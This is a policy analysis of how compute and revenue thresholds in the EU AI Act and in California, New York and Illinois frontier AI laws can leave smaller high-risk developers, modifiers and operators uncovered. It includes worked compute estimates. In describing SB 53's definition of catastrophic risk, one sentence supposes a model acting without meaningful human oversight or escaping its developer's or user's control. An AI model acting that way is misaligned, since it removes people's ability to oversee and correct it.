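# Whether capability and size thresholds in AI rules leave smaller high-risk actors uncovered

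## What is a regulatory perimeter, and who could fall outside one?

A regulatory perimeter separates the people and firms a rule covers from those it does not. Governments that regulate advanced AI have mostly set high thresholds for coverage. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models mainly to those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's law starts at 10^26 operations and reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These rules therefore exclude most people who build, alter or run AI systems, as lawmakers intended. The concern is that some of these people could do as much harm as the companies the rules cover.

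The term comes from financial regulation. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, and its *Perimeter Report 2019/20* uses "perimeter" to mean the boundary between what is regulated and what is not. Government and Parliament set this boundary through legislation, and HM Treasury describes it as defining the activities for which a firm needs the FCA's authorisation. The boundary changes over time. For example, the government has legislated to bring in firms that rate companies on their environmental and social record, under a regime that starts in June 2028. The FCA warns that gaps in the perimeter can leave consumers exposed to unregulated activities.

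A trigger is the fact that brings someone inside. Most triggers are thresholds, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a fixed value, and give those above it more scrutiny. A US business with under $500,000 in annual revenue escapes certain record-keeping duties in this way, and a US bank with $250 billion in assets gets closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A trigger can also be a decision. Under the AI Act the European Commission may designate a model below the compute line as posing systemic risk, as Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*

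### Products, companies and conduct

A model-based rule applies because of some property of the model, such as being trained with more than 10^26 operations. The American limit on lead in children's products works the same way. Any part a child can reach may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead, so a laboratory test of a toy determines whether it complies, regardless of the toymaker's size.

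An entity-based rule applies to a company because of some property of that company. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs, however dangerous the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) sketch an AI version in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

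An activity-based rule applies to people because of what they do. A speed limit, for example, applies to every driver, whatever the car. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such rules for AI "use-based". Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar services.

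Rules that apply to firms, activities or models each leave different gaps. An IMF (2014) diagram sets types of firm against types of activity to show where gaps arise. If a regulator supervises only banks, its rules no longer cover lending that moves to another type of company. A rule on lending would still cover it, but would miss firms that shift into a neighbouring activity the rule does not name. Model-based rules, which the diagram does not cover, have a similar weakness, because someone can build a more dangerous system from existing models without training a new one.

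Ball and Ramakrishnan choose between the approaches by comparing drugs with banks. It makes sense to regulate a drug itself, because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through something its maker does later. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is a reason to regulate the whole company. They place the leading AI developers with the banks, because a stolen algorithmic secret or an employee's sabotage is a serious risk that no property of a model would reveal. They acknowledge that if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the leaders, a rule aimed at the biggest companies would miss them. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how those other developers should be regulated.

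A law's duties need not apply to the same thing as its trigger. For example, a law can use a model's training compute as the trigger but impose duties on the whole company, covering its security and internal governance as well as the model. Lawmakers can also combine triggers. Joining two tests with "or" widens the perimeter, while joining them with "and" narrows it. California used "and" for its "large frontier developers", who must meet both a compute test and a revenue test.

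### Capability, compute and size

People arguing about "big" or "powerful" AI often confuse capability, compute and size. Capability is what a model can do, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train it. Size refers to the business's revenue, spending, staff or number of users.

Lawmakers use compute mainly as a stand-in for capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain the link in steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Every step is a correlation with exceptions, so even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds as a first filter, call compute a very crude proxy for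 risk. One exception is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training.

The quantities also become known at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test capability properly only once the model exists, and nobody can count users before release. A law that imposes duties during training has to use a threshold that can be measured by then.

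#### How to estimate training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100 processor with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, one processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take roughly 53,000 of them.

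For most language models a short formula is close enough:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters active for each token, and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more.

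The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use this formula for dense models, in which every parameter is active all the time. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 1/130 of the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. It is also slightly under 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text. Another model in the same annex has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23, so parameter count alone would rank the two models in the wrong order.

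N must count only active parameters because many models are sparse, using only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. For a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU line. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well above it.

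What counts as training is also open to some dispute, so two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models. The Commission includes later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, and it accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. It excludes the compute used to train the stronger model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. Heim and Koessler would count only the main initial training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to its compute, and at most about 14% in all but one of the cases they knew of. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% of total compute for everything after that run, with many observers expecting the share to grow.

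### Under-inclusion and over-inclusion

Any trigger that stands in for danger will sort some people wrongly. There are two ways to be wrong:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered** | Correct. A lab must test and report on a model that could help plan cyberattacks. | Over-inclusion. A company files safety reports on a large model with no unusual hazards. |
| **Not covered** | Under-inclusion. A small developer's model gives an attacker real help, and no rule required anyone to check. | Correct. The maker of a recipe chatbot carries on undisturbed. |

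Heim and Koessler point out that a low compute threshold risks covering models that pose little danger, while a high one risks missing dangerous models. Moving the threshold mostly trades one error for the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs a trigger that tracks danger more closely, but such triggers are harder to measure. Some error would remain even then because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, most risks rise gradually while a threshold is a sharp cutoff.

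The table simplifies, because danger is a matter of degree. Leaving a handful of mildly risky models in the bottom-left cell would be acceptable if it spared thousands of harmless developers from regulation. Over-inclusion is also easier to notice, because a company carrying a pointless burden will complain, while under-inclusion can go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

Setting a threshold also changes how people behave near it. Toner and Fist, writing up workshops held by two Washington research centres, cite the US rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. They expect AI developers to find similarly creative ways of accounting for compute if the total has serious enough consequences for them.

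Time is another source of error, and it is easy to miss because "frontier" is ambiguous. Toner and Fist note that the word can mean either models at or beyond the current cutting edge or models above some fixed level of risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the first meaning and defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A perimeter based on this definition moves with the field, so a model drops out once it is more than a year behind, even though its abilities haven't changed. Under the second meaning, it would stay in, along with a growing number of other models that reach the same level of risk.

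### Five kinds of smaller actor

"Smaller" can mean less money, less compute or fewer staff, and a firm that is small on one measure can be very large on another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look modest by head count, while a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI would look like a major AI company. A well-funded young lab can spend heavily on chips and sell almost nothing, so a revenue test would group it with small businesses but a spending test would not. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider whether a developer might split its research budget among several legal entities to keep each below a spending threshold, and they reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one.

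Five kinds of actor could end up outside a perimeter drawn by compute or revenue:

1. A low-revenue lab training at frontier scale. It uses as much compute as the leading companies but has little income, perhaps because it has not yet released a product. A compute test covers it, and an added revenue test takes it out of the heavier duties.

2. A developer of general-purpose models below the compute line. Its models do many kinds of task and may do them well, because of better algorithms, better data or distillation from a stronger model. Staff and revenue are beside the point here. A rich company can release a model under the line too, as OpenAI probably did with o1-mini.

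3. A developer of specialised models. These do one kind of work, such as predicting the structure of proteins. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Extra compute would not necessarily bring a specialised model under the EU's general-purpose rules either: artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a model above 10^23 FLOP still falls outside them if it lacks abilities across a broad range of tasks.

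4. A modifier. It takes a model somebody else trained and changes it, most often by fine-tuning. The original developer has already paid for the expensive part. Improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite, so the modifier's own compute bill is a poor guide to what it ends up with.

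5. An operator. It trains nothing. It runs another company's model, or builds software around one so that the model can use a computer and carry out long tasks. Sexton gives OpenClaw, an open-source tool of this kind, as an example of a system that model-level rules will not cover. Compute matters here as well, but it is inference compute, spent while the model is in use, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the training-compute thresholds it surveys takes account of it. The same model often performs better with more time to work on a problem. An operator can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model.

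The categories overlap. A start-up is both a modifier and an operator if it fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and alter) on security data and runs it as an automated hacking tool. So is a single person who does this on rented chips.

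## Which AI developers do the current thresholds cover?

US state frontier AI laws would not cover that person. Of the five kinds of smaller actor, they cover in practice only the low-revenue lab that trains at frontier scale, and they require less of it than of higher-revenue developers. New York and Illinois have copied California's compute and revenue thresholds. The EU's rules apply from a much lower threshold, about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, but require little on safety until a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold.

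| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text (an indicator, not a fixed rule) | Technical documentation, copyright policy | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The above, plus model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
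| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; upper tier also needs revenue above $500 million | Short transparency report and incident reports; upper tier adds a safety framework and risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment and reduction, a process for handling safety incidents | 22 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two tests as California | Close to California's; upper tier also files a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
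| Illinois, SB 315 | Same two tests as California | Close to California's; upper tier also has a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Signing it | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 |

Many of these rules are new or newly enforceable. California's and South Korea's laws took effect in January 2026, New York rewrote its act in March, Illinois passed its own in July, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August.

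Unlike the other arrangements, the White House accord has no threshold. It covers only the six companies that signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord is voluntary. Companies that did not sign have made no commitments under it, whatever their compute or revenue. These include Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop models.

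### The EU's two lines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model only in words, and the 10^23 threshold comes from the European Commission's guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22. The final version raised it tenfold and tied it to what the model can generate, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The change removed real models from coverage, including the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the worked example above, which at 7.5 × 10^22 was over the draft threshold but is under the final one.

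The provider of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must keep its documentation up to date and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source releases. It has to check whether the model is dangerous only if the model is classed as posing systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that Article 51(2) of the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, attack it deliberately to find weaknesses, track and report serious incidents, and secure it. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the high-impact capabilities the compute figure implies.

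The EU applies no revenue test to either threshold. A start-up with no sales would have the same duties as Google if it put a model of the same scale on the European market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) points out.

The duties have applied to new releases since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

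### California's two tiers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American state law of this kind, and the other two states copied its definitions almost word for word. The text (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

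Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

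| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish a website, a contact, the release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use | Summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Company-wide safety | No duty | Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and review it every year |
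| Models in internal use | No duty | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework either |
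| Staff who work on safety incidents | Do not silence or retaliate against those who report serious danger | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The transparency report in the lighter tier covers basic product information, and a developer could complete all seven items without having tested the model. The developer needs to produce a report only when it makes a model available to a third party, not when it keeps the model to itself. If a lab with little revenue trained the most capable model in the world and used it only for its own research, it would have to report incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections. It would not have to assess the model or tell the state what the model could do.

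Enforcement is also weaker for smaller frontier developers. The statute requires every frontier developer to report incidents, although *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes this as a duty of large developers. Only large developers can be fined for failing to report. A smaller developer's employees can still sue over retaliation, and a court can award them legal fees.

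The act has almost no effect on models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because of both its definitions and its list of duties. Every kind of "critical safety incident" it defines has to involve a frontier model, so if a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations helped someone carry out a mass poisoning, the act would not require anyone to report it. The act encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models. This encouragement does not extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

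The whistleblower rules are the one exception. They define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models in general, so they protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a danger from one of its smaller models. The act does not extend this protection to employees of companies that make only smaller models.

### How SB 53 narrowed

The bill started out wider. It followed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists what the new bill had lost on its way through the legislature and attributes the changes to opponents' concerns. Several of them bear on who is covered:

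- The revenue line for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold dropped out.
- Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue got a less demanding transparency report.
- The Attorney General lost a proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature instead.

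The new revenue threshold matters most to a company that trains at frontier scale and has sales of, for example, $300 million. Such a company would have been a large developer under the earlier threshold, but under the final one it must provide a page of basic information and incident reports. For companies that remained in the upper tier, the amendments dropped independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

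Removing the smaller models affected big companies as well. A developer with billions in revenue now has no duty to publish anything about a foundation model it trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is.

The legislature found that smaller companies' foundation models, and others behind the frontier, could one day create a serious danger of catastrophe, and that the state might then need more legislation. It also stated its aim of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Lawmakers therefore saw the possible gap and accepted it for now. They did not set a date for closing it or state in the finding what evidence would justify doing so. The yearly recommendations, due from January 2027, are meant to keep the definitions focused on the frontier and on "well-resourced" developers, not to identify risks below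 the frontier.

### New York and Illinois

New York narrowed its RAISE Act after the governor had signed it. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the December 2025 version placed its duties on large developers, defined by their spending, and counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the compute to make it cost more than $5 million. A developer counted as large if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, regardless of its revenue.

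On 27 March 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text repealed the old article and adopted California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. It has no separate rule for distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

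The old spending test would have covered a lab that trains at frontier scale but sells nothing. The final act puts such a lab in the lighter tier. The distillation rule would not have covered small companies, because a firm that spent $5 million distilling one model, and little else, would have been far below the $100 million spending threshold. It did cover cheap distilled models made by large developers. The final act also leaves those models out, unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

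New York's act still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of running the new oversight office. The act exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, even if that research reaches frontier scale. As in California, fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to large frontier developers.

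Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring a yearly audit of each large developer's compliance. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. But the audit requirement applies only to the upper tier, so it adds duties for companies that were already covered and doesn't extend coverage to any others.

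The act that passed in Illinois contains no findings, so it omits California's finding that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly had repeated that finding.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because their tests are nearly the same and frontier developers operate in all three states. But a developer that falls below the 10^26 threshold in California also falls below it in New York and Illinois, so no state's law covers the developers that another's leaves out.

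### Where particular developers fall

The current thresholds clearly cover OpenAI. It has trained models using more than 10^26 operations and its annual revenue is many times $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer in all three states. Its biggest models are also well over the EU's systemic-risk line. The thresholds just as clearly cover DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind sells little under its own name, but the revenue test adds up all companies under common control, so the sales of its parent, Alphabet, count.

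#### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The founders said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, and investors have since given it billions of dollars. A lab that follows this plan has no product sales, and investment does not count as revenue, so it stays below the revenue threshold for the upper tier however much it raises or spends.

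The developer has not published its training compute, which determines whether it is in the lower tier of California's SB 53. If it has started a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, it is already a frontier developer under that law. If not, SB 53 does not apply to it. The EU's duties would begin when it put a model on the market, which could be years away under its own plan.

Under New York's original spending test, such a lab would have counted as large once it had trained a frontier model and spent $100 million on compute for it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's August 2026 plan for a federal law, likewise combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in training spending over the past year. Measuring spending instead of earnings makes no difference for OpenAI, but it changes how the law treats a company like Safe Superintelligence.

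#### Thinking Machines Lab

A company can also be in the lower tier because the law uses the previous year's revenue. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, launched its first product, a service for fine-tuning models, that October. Its 2025 revenue therefore came from at most three months of sales and was almost certainly below $500 million. California uses that figure throughout 2026, however much the company sells that year. As with Safe Superintelligence, revenue matters only if the company has begun training its own model with more than 10^26 operations.

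The delay can last most of a year. A lab that starts selling in January and earns a steady $100 million a month would pass $500 million at the start of June but stay in the lighter tier until the end of December. Any model it releases in those seven months needs only the short transparency report. This gap is temporary, and the lab would know months ahead that the fuller duties were coming, so it is a smaller problem than a lab staying in the lighter tier permanently because it never has revenue.

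#### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and had 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU classes the model as general-purpose, which carries lighter duties, and SB 53 does not cover it. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that SB 53 would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models at that time either.

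The rules can also cover Chinese developers. New York's act, for instance, applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If DeepSeek trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and offered it there, the act would formally apply, although collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou could be hard. The revenue test would then include the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund whose founder also controls DeepSeek, because companies under common control count together.

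### When outsiders do not know the compute

These classifications rest on numbers that developers often keep to themselves. How much that matters depends on how close a model is to a line, and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a good test. It has 49 billion active parameters. Turning the compute formula round gives the number of training tokens at which it would reach 10^25:

D ≈ C ÷ (6 × N) = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13

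That is 34 trillion tokens. For 10^26 the answer is ten times as large, 340 trillion.

Mistral Large 4 would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations with about 34 trillion training tokens. That amount is realistic, since the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's own examples had 36 trillion. Training Mistral Large 4 on 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold, while 30 trillion would take 0.88 × 10^25, just under it. Training after the main run also counts. If it made up 10 to 20% of the total, the range Ball and Ramakrishnan reported for the industry, the model would cross the threshold with 27 to 31 trillion tokens in the main run. The parameter count alone therefore cannot settle whether the model is presumed to pose systemic risk. And since the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure,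 even an honest estimate by the developer could fall above or below the threshold.

An outsider can be fairly confident that Mistral Large 4 is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations without knowing its exact training compute. Reaching that threshold would take more than nine times as many tokens as the 36-trillion-token example, or a very large amount of later training. Secrecy is the biggest problem for models within about a factor of two of a threshold, and for models nobody outside the company has seen.

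The state laws will do little to reveal either kind. In AGORA's text, a frontier developer does not have to publish training compute in its transparency report. A developer that considers itself below the threshold files nothing, so there is no statement to check. From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but a developer could be missing from those lists because it used too little compute, had too little revenue or failed to file.

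California's lawmakers seem to have noticed the difficulty. They told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that parties other than the developer can verify when it recommends new ones. Revenue is easier to verify than compute, at least for companies that publish their accounts, but the private labs for which the revenue test matters most do not have to publish theirs.

### How many models are over the lines?

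*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and two with more than 10^26. The number of companies was smaller, since one company can have several models above a threshold. In the same month, artificialintelligenceact.eu estimated that 11 providers worldwide had a model above 10^25.

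More recent statements about the higher threshold, 10^26, are vaguer. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that October that only a few models exceeded it, including ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major labs would probably cross it soon. In August 2026, ARI still described it as a level that only the largest training runs reach, without giving a number. The earlier figure of two is therefore too low for today, and the current number is uncertain.

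Kumar and Manning also projected how the totals would grow. They estimated how much compute the world would use for AI each year, assigned a share of it to training models that companies would release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They assumed total compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with the lower one given three times the weight. They describe that weighting as subjective.

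| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The projection counts models, and not all of them will come under the laws. Some companies will release their models only in China, for example, and the EU may not treat every large image or video generator as general-purpose. The projection also misses some lesser-known models, because its database includes only notable ones, such as those with many users or high training costs. It also excludes models that companies never release, although in the American states training one is enough to make a company a frontier developer.

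If 45 models pass 10^26 by the end of 2028, which is the low end of the projection, the compute test will cover more than a few leading labs, including some companies that count as small today. Those with revenue above $500 million will have to assess and manage catastrophic risk, while the rest will only have to publish basic facts about their models.

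## Why did lawmakers leave smaller developers out?

Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller developers the cost of the rules, and they expected the worst dangers to appear first in the most expensive models. In early July 2025 the draft of SB 53 had only a compute test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a revenue test, initially set at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A California Legislature analysis quotes a statement that the bill "only focuses on well-resourced AI companies". The same statement praises the bill's plan for a public computing cluster to help start-ups and researchers develop large AI systems, so the bill's backers hoped that more small organisations would train large models. Anthropic, a large developer that endorsed the bill, argued that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models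 and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

High compliance costs and low risk are separate reasons to exempt smaller developers, since a start-up that cannot afford an audit may still have a dangerous model. An exemption can also reduce a developer's duties, delay them or remove them entirely, and an argument that justifies one of these may not justify the others.

### Compute as a first filter

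Regulators want to oversee the most dangerous models, but they can identify them reliably only by running expensive tests on finished ones. Heim and Koessler therefore look for a cheaper measure that would rule out most models before any testing starts. They think training compute is the best one available, partly because it tends to rise with capability. Developers also have to estimate compute before starting a training run that costs millions of dollars, so a law can require them to protect the model from theft during training. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud company can tell how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

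Heim and Koessler also consider compute hard to game. With the same training methods, a developer that uses less compute to avoid the rule gets a weaker model. If the threshold were a benchmark score, a developer might lower that score and keep most of the model's abilities. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler expected this to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually. That expectation already looks less secure, since, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding within months of o1's release.

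The reason most relevant to small developers is that training with more compute costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price of $1.80 per chip per hour and left out staff and earlier experiments, so a real developer would spend more. A student or a ten-person start-up without big investors cannot afford this, so a compute threshold excludes them without any test of company size.

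Heim and Koessler argue that because compute is a crude measure of risk, crossing a compute threshold should trigger only light or provisional duties. They would require a developer that crosses it to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would then determine which precautions the developer must keep and which it may drop as unnecessary. They compare this approach to American environmental assessments, in which a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller study.

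Transformer's 2024 opinion article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage design. It argues that if regulators dropped compute thresholds and judged every new model on its measured capabilities, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that were never likely to be dangerous. Only the largest companies could easily afford this, so the change would hurt small developers most, even if it were meant to be fairer to them.

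This is a good argument for not requiring catastrophic-risk tests on models far below the threshold, but it does not show that those models should be free of all duties. Heim and Koessler themselves want copyright and privacy rules to cover general-purpose models of any size, and they say that criminal law and liability for damage should not depend on compute. The argument is also weaker for models just below the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 9 × 10^25 operations costs about $63 million. A developer that can pay this is hardly short of money, yet California's act gives it no duties if it has never trained a larger model.

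The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. At that rate, the price of a training run of 10^26 operations falls from $70 million to $7 million in about seven years. The threshold would then gradually cover less wealthy developers, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, and that is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators will have to revise the threshold, but that it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it.

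### Early warning from the frontier

The expectation that new dangers will appear first in the costliest models has its own supporting theory. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how money becomes performance in two steps:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance, p, and improves as algorithms get better. When either function improves, a fixed level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

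Image recognition shows how large the combined change can be. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, halved every nine months. Over four years, those rates make the chips 4 times cheaper per operation and the algorithms about 40 times more efficient:

4 × 40 = 160

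Training that cost $1,000 at the start would therefore cost about $6 at the end. The actual cost of reaching that accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues then imagine a leading company, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a different budget. At first none of them can train a model with a particular dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the leading company becomes able to train one first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the individual. By then the leading company has moved further ahead, because the same improvements helped it too. In practice its lead may grow even faster, since the biggest developers have also increased their spending and now keep many of their algorithms secret.

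The theory gives regulators a reason to focus on the leading developers even if they worry more about everyone else. Tests on a leading model can show what cheaper models will be able to do later. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time before a capability reaches malicious or careless people. During this period, a government could, for example, require screening of DNA orders or have the leaders' stronger models find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The later section on general-purpose models discusses how long the period lasts.

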